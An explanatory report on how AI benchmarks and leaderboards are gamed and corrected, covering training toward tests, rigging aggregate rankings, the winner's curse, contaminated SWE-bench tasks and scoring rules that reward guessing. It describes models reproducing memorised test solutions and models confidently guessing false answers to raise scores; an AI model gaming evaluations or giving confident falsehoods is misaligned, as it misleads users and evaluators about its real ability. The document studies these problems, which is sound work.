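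Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers gave the practice material only to a set of older models. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than copies that had not received it, leads similar to those the newer models originally had.

In the second, they changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests normally check which of several answers a model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, without showing it the options. In this format the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When they removed the list from MMLU, the newer models' lead on that test almost disappeared.

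The newer models were therefore better at multiple-choice questions but did not clearly have more knowledge. Memorised test answers probably do not explain their lead, because it appeared or disappeared depending on the question format.

How much this training improved quality depends on the test. Few users need a chatbot to answer multiple-choice questions, so most of the gain on MMLU was exam technique. But a model that solves more word problems like those in GSM8K without further training is more useful to people who need such problems solved. The GSM8K result shows that older models could have caught up with some further training, but the newer ones were still better at the time.

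The exact figures may not apply to current models, because the models in this study are now old and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results for 36 models that developers had already trained to follow instructions or chat.

Training toward the same benchmark may also make models more alike. Raman and colleagues argue that a common benchmark can lead competing developers to invest in the same abilities, even though competition might otherwise encourage them to specialise.

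### Rankings after equal preparation

Before the models had equal practice, the Qwen 1.5 models clearly beat the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and the Pythia models did no better than chance. Afterwards, none of the three families was better than the others for the same computing power.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training toward a benchmark to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers likewise think it is futile to forbid training toward a benchmark, and they propose giving every model the same amount before the test.

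Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried this on a larger scale in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark, then checked whether the models ranked in the same order across benchmarks.

Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average agreement rose from 0.52 before the practice to 0.76 after it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks on average put about 76% of model pairs in the same order before and 88% after. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two maths tests, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

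Benchmarks can agree on a ranking that is wrong. After equal practice, a single factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with the computing power used in training. The benchmarks may therefore agree partly because practice removes other differences between models that a user might care about.

A comparison with ordinary text is more reassuring. Zhang and colleagues ranked most of the models by how well they predicted articles and posts from 2025, which none of them could have read during their original training. The average agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74 after the models had equal practice.

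The researchers describe the result as a ranking of models' potential. The ranking suits a company that plans to adapt a model to its own work, but someone choosing a chatbot needs to know how well each one performs now.

The method also needs practice material, which many benchmarks lack. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) avoids this problem by training each model on one example and then on the benchmark's remaining questions. On two maths tests, GSM8K and MathQA, this brought the rankings into agreement about as well as separate training data did. But an organiser must still be able to train the models, and some companies don't make this easy for their commercial ones. The method would therefore be hard to use for a public leaderboard of those models.

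### How many tasks it takes to rig a ranking

Many benchmarks combine results from dozens of tasks, so a developer who wants first place may need to train on only some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many by treating the benchmark as an election. Each task is a voter that ranks the candidates, which are the models. Training a model on a task's test items is like bribing that voter to put the model first.

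The answer depends on how the benchmark combines scores across tasks. In an invented example, the developer of model C wants to overtake models A and B. Training on a task raises C's score on it to 100 and leaves its other scores unchanged.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 | 65 |
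| C | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 20 | 60 |

- **Average score: one task.** Training on task 5 adds 80 points there, which lifts C's average to 76.
- **Median score: three tasks.** A's middle score is 80, so C needs at least 80 on three of the five tasks.
- **Pairwise majority: three tasks.** C has to match or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks, which means three out of five.
- **Mean win rate: four tasks.** On each task, a model's win rate is the share of models, including itself, that it matches or beats. With three trained tasks, C averages 73% and A 80%. With four, C averages 87% and A 73%.

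An average score is easy to manipulate because one very large gain on a single test can make up for losses on all the others. Mean win rate depends only on how many other models a model beats on each test, so a score of 100 counts no more than a narrow first place.

The table shows how many tasks the typical model would have to train on to rank first on two real benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning tasks.

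| Way of combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The last figure is so high because a typical model beats only about half of the others on a task. If the leader beats 95% of the other models on average, a typical model has to come first on about 90% of the tasks to catch up.

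Models near the top need training on fewer subjects to reach first place. Under the average score, three of the 22 models on MMLU could rank first after training on five subjects or fewer, including the existing leader, which needs no training. Under mean win rate, only the leader meets this condition.

These calculations assume that training on a task always produces a perfect score and never harms the model's other results, so a developer might need more tasks than the table shows.

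The number of tasks may also matter less than it seems. A benchmark's tasks are usually released together, so a developer willing to train on 16 subjects could easily train on all 57. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* notes that covering more tasks costs more and raises the risk of detection, but detection is difficult when companies keep their training data secret.

Mean win rate has a drawback too, because adding or removing a weak model can change the order of the others. Partly for this reason, Stanford's HELM project used average scores instead for a new leaderboard in 2025.

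### The winner's curse

As on Arena, the leader on a fixed test tends to have benefited from luck, even if every developer submits only one model. This is the winner's curse, and hiding the questions doesn't prevent it. Suppose ten models can each solve 78% of all programming tasks of a certain kind. On a test of 500 such tasks, luck will typically move each score up or down by about 1.9 points, and the highest score will average almost 81% if the models' luck is independent. In practice, the same tasks tend to be easy for different models, so much of their luck is shared and the effect is smaller.

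Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the size of the curse on 14 benchmarks. Their method treats the benchmark's own tasks as a stand-in for all the tasks it could have used. For SWE-bench Verified, a coding test with 500 tasks, it works like this:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on these tasks.
3. Calculate how far the winner's score on them exceeds the same model's score on all 500.
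4. Repeat this 5,000 times and take the average.
5. Multiply the average by 0.73, the square root of 268/500, because luck has less effect on a larger test.
6. Subtract the result from the leader's published score.

The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The table gives the results for five of the benchmarks. The last column shows how many models, including the leader, the method could not clearly separate from the leader.

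| Benchmark | Tasks | Leader's score | Corrected score | Models in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (users' requests) | 988 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 of 63 |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 500 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 of 173 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 98.2% | 98.1% | 1 of 7 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 of 7 |
| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 of 81 |

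Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded one point on seven of them. Twelve benchmarks had more than one model in the top group. The largest corrections were on the tests with only 50 tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that halving the curse takes about four times as many tasks.

They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's first score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it.

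The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. Seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.9-point correction, and the typical rise of 0.8 points represents just four tasks. This is good reason to doubt that each new leader was better than the last, but the year's overall progress was real. Luck also raised the previous leaders' scores, so much of it cancels out when comparing one leader with the next, and the many small rises add up to a large one.

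The correction adjusts only for luck in the choice of tasks. If a leading model scores high because its training data included the answers, its corrected score will still be too high.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had that problem too. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a real bug or feature request that programmers had already resolved. A model receives the description and the code from before the change, and writes its own solution. The model succeeds if its code passes automated tests that it can't see.

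Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, and some task descriptions were too vague. OpenAI therefore asked software engineers to review 1,699 tasks, with three people checking each one, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. AI companies then widely cited the score when announcing new models.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, more slowly than before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an investigation into whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

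They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- **Tests that were too strict (49 tasks).** In one task, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the description never mentioned. A correct solution that used any other name failed.
- **Tests that checked for extra work (26 tasks).** One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. Models often fixed the fault they knew about and failed on the other two.
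- **Other faults (7 tasks).**

These 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them required inside knowledge to pass, a model without it could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

Some models did have inside knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this setting had probably appeared in a later version of the software.

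The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month rise. That doesn't prove that contamination caused the rise, since the model may have guessed some of the required details and earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI then tested models from three companies for contamination. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task, making up to 15 attempts per task to draw out details. Each model could reproduce the original programmers' solution or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini gave both after receiving only the task's ID number.

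This is strong evidence that all three models were trained on some of the tasks. It gives little indication of how many points they gained as a result, because OpenAI did not publish the number of affected tasks or a corrected score for any model. OpenAI also competes with the other two companies, although it published examples from its own model as well as theirs.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data, rather than better programming. It stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. In the model of real work and gaming, the faulty tests lowered a, because better programming did not raise the score on many of the remaining tasks, and the public solutions raised b.

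OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark with longer tasks and, as far as it could tell, much less contamination, but later withdrew that advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. When OpenAI checked the tasks, AI agents working with a researcher found 200 of them broken, and human engineers found 249 broken.

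A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks were sound even by the lower count of faults, so the best model must have passed at least 56 faulty ones. The agents found only about 30 tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 others despite strict tests or unclear instructions. Good guesses or contamination could explain those passes, or the faults may have been less serious than they looked.

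A rise of 57 points is too large for the winner's curse to explain, and models very probably became better programmers. But about 30% of the tasks are broken, so the score can't measure how much they improved. OpenAI now hopes that experienced programmers will write new tasks for testing models, instead of taking them from old projects.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

A benchmark that uses each question only once can also miss part of a model's quality. A model that gets a simple request right today may get it wrong tomorrow, and a user who relies on it every day will notice. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

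The questions come in groups of four closely related ones. Kelly and colleagues, who work at Google, tested 18 models. They calculated an ordinary score for a single try and a stricter score that requires correct answers across all repeated tries and related questions. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

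Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The lower figure therefore mostly reflects the effect of a 3% error rate on someone who needs several correct answers, rather than a separate weakness. A job with 20 such steps would be completed without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

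The stricter score is still useful for a leaderboard because it spreads the best models over 12 points instead of two. This gives developers more reason to work on the last few errors, which might otherwise seem too small to matter. But with only 136 groups of questions, a score of 86% has a margin of error of roughly six points, so models with close scores may not differ in ability.

Models probably fail less often on easy tasks in general than they do on this exam. Kelly and colleagues chose questions partly for how surprising it would be if a leading model got them wrong, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. The main one was visual perception, which accounted for 73% of wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

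Google tested its own models along with its competitors', but this doesn't seem to have decided the result. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that a competitor's model came first.

Google has published only about 20% of the questions, which makes it harder to train on the rest. Developers can still train a model on similar questions, for instance by having it count objects in thousands of new pictures. If the model then counts better in pictures it has never seen, users benefit as well.

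## Accuracy rankings and guessing by language models

A ranking by accuracy can put the less reliable of two models on top. Suppose two language models take a test of 100 factual questions, and each can reliably answer 60 of them. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores 64% and the first 60%, although the second gave 36 false answers and the first gave none.

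Accuracy rankings give 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. The same was true in the high-school course that took no points off for errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is one reason models still hallucinate, or confidently produce plausible falsehoods. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The team asked one model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three tries.

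Their explanation starts before benchmarks are involved, when a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of people who aren't famous, so a model can't work out one birthday from the others. Kalai and Vempala (2023) showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model which predicts text well should therefore produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

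Developers then train the model further, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and colleagues accept that this removes many errors, such as common misconceptions, but argue that benchmarks hold back further progress. They reviewed ten popular ones, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. In four of the ten, another language model marks the answers and may occasionally accept a wrong one that sounds right.

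### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for errors and to state the penalty in the question. The organiser chooses a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a chance p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

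This is above 0 only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. To get the highest score, a model should therefore answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and decline otherwise.

With t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) If a model has a 20% chance of being right, its expected score from answering is 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, so it would score better by declining. The table shows the expected score from answering at other thresholds.

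| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | 20% chance of being right | 80% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used similar penalties for wrong answers. Researchers had also tried them on language models, but mostly in specialized hallucination tests and without telling the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues want them in the main benchmarks, because a model that does well on one hallucination test but scores lower on nine accuracy tests will still look worse overall.

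Someone has to choose t, and no single value suits everyone. A person asking about drug doses needs a higher threshold than a person playing a quiz. Kalai and colleagues concede this but argue that even an arbitrary threshold is fair if the instructions state it. An organiser can also run the same questions at several thresholds. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it at 0.75 and decline at 0.9, so a model that answers every time is not following the instructions.

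Penalties for wrong answers suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) argues that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, whereas a model should never make up a fact. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, but someone who asks for a date usually can't tell a real one from an invented one.

### How AA-Omniscience counts guesses

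Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) cite Kalai and colleagues when explaining why the test penalises errors. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 0, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. The net score runs from −100 to 100.

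The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of a model's misses on which it gave a wrong answer. It excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are false.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, the highest setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If, for illustration, it had known the answers to 65% of the questions, it would have been wrong on about 21% of all the questions. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 and the two Gemini models in the next table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published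 three weeks earlier. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from the published ones, and the last column applies the 3-point penalty to the same answers.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | about 22% | about 69% | 46 | about 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about 13 |
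| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 | about 42 |

Claude Fable 5.1 ranks first of the four models on accuracy and last with a penalty of 3 per error. The last column shows how much the order depends on the penalty. It isn't a forecast, since the models might have declined more often if the instructions had told them about the heavier penalty.

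The model with the lowest hallucination rate isn't necessarily the most useful either. Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 10 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Argon, but also two or three more wrong ones, and many users would accept that trade. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and be useless. A leaderboard that ranked models only by hallucination rate would therefore encourage the opposite kind of gaming, with models declining too many questions instead of guessing too often.

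Artificial Analysis' main index uses both measures. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, turned round so that higher is better, makes up 5%, as Artificial Analysis (2026) explained when it announced the latest version. Accuracy has twice the weight, so the index might seem to encourage guessing. It doesn't, as an example shows:

1. A model gets 65 of 100 questions right and 17 wrong, and declines 18. Its hallucination rate is 17/35, or 48.6%.
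2. Suppose it answers one of the declined questions and is right. The extra accuracy adds 0.10 points to its index score. But it now has only 34 misses, so its rate rises to 17/34, or 50%, which costs 0.07 points. It gains 0.03.
3. Suppose instead that it is wrong. Its rate rises to 18/35, or 51.4%, and it loses 0.14 points.
4. The extra answer is therefore worth giving only if the model is more than about 83% sure.

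For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, the threshold is about 58%. The index thus discourages guessing more than the net score does, most of all for models that already guess a lot. This seems to be a side effect of measuring errors as a share of misses.

### Whether leaderboards cause the guessing

Guessing raises a model's expected score when wrong answers aren't penalized. Whether leaderboards have made models guess more is harder to establish. For that to have happened, developers would have to train their models on right-or-wrong scoring, or choose the versions that do best on it, and the models would have to guess more as a result. Kalai and colleagues base their argument for this effect on the scoring rules, not on an experiment that trained models under different rules.

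Developers do prepare models for benchmarks, as the newer models' skill at multiple-choice questions suggests, so the argument is plausible. Other parts of training could have the same effect, though. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that right-or-wrong grading favours guessing, but it also lists training on human feedback as a source of overconfidence, because it can reward a confident answer whether or not it is correct. A company that used this training could end up with a model that guesses confidently even if nobody published a ranking. But Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which training on human feedback reduced hallucinations, so its overall effect is unclear.

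The differences between companies are also hard to explain with a simple version of the theory. When AA-Omniscience came out, every large developer had spent years competing on much the same accuracy tests. Yet Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate below 30%, and two larger Claude models had rates of 48%. Artificial Analysis (2025) found a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released the same month as the benchmark. Accuracy leaderboards may have pushed all of the companies towards guessing, but each evidently had a good deal of choice in how much its models guessed.

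A direct test would be to train copies of one model, some with a penalty for errors and some without, and compare how often they guess on questions unlike those in training. If the copies trained without a penalty guessed no more often than the others, that would cast serious doubt on the theory.

### After a ranking began to penalise errors

Another way to test the theory is to see what developers did once their models began to lose points for guessing on a well-known ranking. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes how, in January 2026, Artificial Analysis added a test of recalling facts without guessing to its main index. The table gives hallucination rates on the original version of AA-Omniscience.

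| Company | Earlier model | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, November 2025: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, early 2026: about 50%; Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026: 15% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra's predecessor: 92% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: 51% |

The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which reported a drop of 38 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon scores 15% here and 4% in the earlier table because the two versions of the test have different questions, so rates shouldn't be compared across versions.

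These are large changes, and the models lost little knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts that model's accuracy at 50%, five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's. When GPT-6 Astra was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that its accuracy had risen slightly while its rate had fallen by 41 points. Much of the earlier guessing was therefore avoidable, which supports Kalai and colleagues' view that hallucination after training depends partly on what developers reward.

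The timing is weaker evidence that the ranking caused the change. All the companies faced the new index at once, so there's no comparison group, and they had other reasons to reduce false answers, such as customer complaints. OpenAI was also slow to change. Its researchers had published the argument in September 2025, but the model that GPT-6 Astra replaced a year later still gave wrong answers to 92% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

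The improvement has not been steady either. On version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 50% in October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra had 59% in November. That rise lowered the newer model's index score by less than half a point, but the model still gained five points overall and moved into second place. Caution does raise a model's score, but only slightly. If GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Gemini 4 Carbon's 11% without losing any right answers, it would have scored about 2.4 points higher. That is more than the one-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 in the same ranking, but less than a company can gain by improving its model in other ways.

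A lower rate on this test could also reflect a new kind of gaming, if developers trained their models on its published questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on public and private questions. Net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, so memorised questions probably don't explain the results. The check can't rule out that models have learned to decline obscure quiz questions specifically but still invent details when they write a biography or a legal summary.

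Kalai and colleagues mainly asked organisers to change existing benchmarks, and Artificial Analysis has begun to do so. The firm says its Decision Index now uses multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an option to decline. In its version of a benchmark for legal work, a document that meets every marking criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication. But 10% of the firm's main index comes from a revised set of Humanity's Last Exam questions that still counts only right answers, so models are not penalised for guessing wrong.

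## Whether findings about learners and walkers apply to AI developers

Most evidence that leaderboards change effort comes from studies of people with little at stake, such as students and walkers. AI companies can have far more at stake, and they can raise their scores in ways that students and walkers can't. The table compares the settings.

| | Courses and learning apps | Fitness apps | Kaggle | Arena | Fixed AI benchmarks |
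|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Learners | Walkers | People and teams | Mostly companies | Mostly companies |
| What a high rank brings | Mostly status | Mostly status | Prize money | Publicity, perhaps sales | Publicity, perhaps sales |
| Cheap ways to raise the score | Few in most courses, many on Duolingo | Shaking the step counter | Overfitting, which doesn't help anyone win | Pleasing style, picking a lucky version | Training on similar questions or the test itself |
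| Unpublished attempts | Rarely matter | None | Limited, and Kaggle scores them all | No fixed limit | Unlimited if the questions are public |
| Separate measure of quality | Sometimes an exam | Rarely | Private score | None | Sometimes hidden questions |
| Organiser | Teacher or app company | App company | Kaggle, for a sponsor | A company that sells testing to developers it ranks | Universities, testing firms, AI companies |

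Kaggle is the most useful comparison because its contestants do much the same work as AI companies but have little reason to overfit. This suggests that having a separate measure of quality matters more than whether the participants are people or companies.

The value of a high rank to an AI company is uncertain. Singh and colleagues describe Arena as having enormous influence on the media, the industry and academic research, but that influence may not lead to sales. A high rank also may not reflect a better model. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that adding ten copies of a carefully chosen model to a ranking based on votes typically moved another model up 1 to 7 places, without any improvement in that model.

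Another large difference is that AI developers can test many versions privately and publish only the best, while a walker can't repeat the same week 27 times. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a rule that would make extra versions less useful. The developer states which of its two versions is better, and the other can't receive a higher score. If the developer names version A, and A scores 1,480 while B scores 1,500, B's score becomes 1,480. A developer that has to choose before seeing the votes can no longer pick whichever version scored highest by luck.

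The rule gives some developers a reason to lie. A company that has no chance of topping the overall list might still be able to lead the list of open models. It could claim that its open model is better than its closed one, even if it knows the opposite is true, to keep the open model's score from being cut.

### Whether rankings make AI companies work harder

No known experiment has compared AI companies that see a ranking with AI companies that don't. Such an experiment would be hard to run because public rankings are visible to everyone and there are few large developers to divide into groups. The people in Gill's laboratory earned a flat wage and had little other reason to work hard, so a rank could make a visible difference to their effort. AI companies would compete for customers and investors even without leaderboards, so a rank may add little to the pressure they already face.

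The nearest substitutes for a controlled trial of AI developers both fall short. The Kaggle trial withheld a leaderboard, but its participants were students competing for a $50 gift card. When Artificial Analysis began to penalise guessing in its main index, the change affected real AI companies, but it applied to all of them at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

Arena could provide a better natural experiment by adding a new category, such as legal questions. Researchers could use its old votes on such questions to measure how fast models were improving before the category had its own ranking. If models then improved faster on legal questions than on other subjects, the ranking probably led developers to put more effort there. This would not show that total effort had risen, since developers might have moved people from other work.

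### A game in which all investment improves the model

Without an experiment, researchers have turned to theory and to records of past releases. Raman and colleagues use both. In their game, each developer decides how much to invest in each of several capabilities, such as coding and writing, and tries to make the following as large as possible:

s₁·P₁ + s₂·P₂ + … − C

Here s is a capability's share of the overall evaluation, P is the developer's average chance of beating a rival at it, and C is the cost of the total investment. Developers can differ in how much capability they get from the same investment. One of the paper's examples works like this, with names added for the companies and capabilities:

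1. Coding and writing each make up half of the evaluation. Company A gets four times as much from investing in coding as from investing in writing, and company B the reverse.
2. A invests one unit in coding, and B invests one unit in writing. Each unit costs as much as 5.6 percentage points of win rate.
3. A now wins two-thirds of the coding comparisons and one-third of the writing comparisons.
4. A little more work on coding would bring A only what it costs, and work on writing would bring half its cost. A has no reason to change its plan, and neither does B.

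If two companies invest in their models and improve them equally, each still wins half of the comparisons between them, as it would if neither had invested. The spending gives neither company an advantage over the other, but users get two better models.

Developers with the same abilities can settle on the same plan, and those with nearly the same abilities on similar plans, as long as small differences don't upset the balance between them. Large differences in what developers do well can keep their models distinct, as in the example. But in another of the paper's examples, two developers invest in entirely different things and still end up with almost the same mix of strengths, because both are aiming at the capability that makes up 65% of the evaluation.

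In this game, all investment improves the model, and no developer can raise its win rate by flattering voters or training on test questions. We therefore can't use the game to find out whether a ranking lowers quality.

### What happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues also examined Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They compared the ratings of each developer's highest-rated model in eight categories, adjusting for the model's overall strength and the average rating in each category, to identify what each developer was unusually good or bad at.

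In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did better than its overall strength would suggest in every quarter, or worse in every quarter. Cohere, for example, consistently did better in creative writing. If each quarter were a coin toss, hardly any combination would be so consistent. However, a model that remains a developer's best for several quarters is counted more than once, so the quarters are not independent.

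The method can't detect a change that all developers share. If every company moved effort from creative writing to coding, subtracting the category averages would hide the move. The differences between developers grew and then shrank, so their models may be becoming more alike even though some strengths have lasted.

Developers improved most in the categories where they had been furthest behind. Across 106 releases by 12 developers, each additional 10 points behind the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 points more improvement in the developer's next model. The likely range is about 2.5 to 7.1 points.

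This looks like effort directed at weaknesses, but regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, since a model whose maths training went badly will usually have a successor that is better at maths even without extra effort. Raman and colleagues' checks suggest that luck in the votes explains only a small part of the pattern, but they don't remove the effect of real changes in ability from one model to the next.

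The game gives another reason to doubt that the ranking caused developers to catch up. Under Arena's rating formula, a small improvement raises a model's win rate most when the two models are level, and less when one is far behind. Developers in the game catch up because improvement is easier where they lag, which would also be true without a leaderboard.

The competition became closer as well. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead over the tenth fell by 53%, and its lead over the fiftieth fell by 66%. Demand also spread out on OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many companies. The effective number of developers there rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. This measure gives less weight to developers that few people use. It would be 5 if five developers had equal shares, but about 1.5 if one had 80% and the other four had 5% each.

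These figures measure results, not effort. Raman and colleagues did not measure developers' spending or working hours, and published research or cheaper computing could help a company catch up without extra effort. They also say their results don't establish that evaluation caused the changes.

The effect on quality is also unclear from these figures. Both the gaps and the improvements are based on Arena votes, so a model that had only learned to please voters would count as having caught up. Use on OpenRouter is somewhat better evidence because people there are choosing a tool for their own work, but they may choose a model because of its rank, and some of the traffic comes from software that picks a model automatically.

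### A game in which extra training raises only the score

*Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption. Each model in its game has a fixed quality, and the developer decides only how much extra training to give the model for the benchmark, which raises its score but not its quality. The reward for each place is at least as large as the reward for the place below, and developers know how good their rivals' models are.

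They also assume that a better model scores higher after the same training, and that each further unit of training raises the score by less. Finally, they assume that the extra training a weaker model needs to match a better one does not shrink as the target score rises.

If overtaking the next model always costs at least as much as the higher place is worth, nobody trains for the benchmark, and the models rank in order of quality. If overtaking is worthwhile anywhere on the list, the contest has no stable outcome. An invented example with two companies shows why:

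1. A's model is slightly better than B's. First place is worth 10 more than second, and B can overtake for 2.
2. B does the extra training and takes first place.
3. A trains a little more and takes it back, and the two go on outdoing each other.
4. Eventually, overtaking would cost B more than 10, so B does best to give up its extra training.
5. A then no longer needs extra training to stay ahead. Once A stops, B can overtake for 2 again.

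Real companies can't recover what they have already spent, but the cycle can start again with each new model. A ranking of close rivals could therefore keep encouraging work that doesn't help users. The proof covers only fixed levels of effort, so it doesn't rule out an equilibrium in which companies vary their effort unpredictably.

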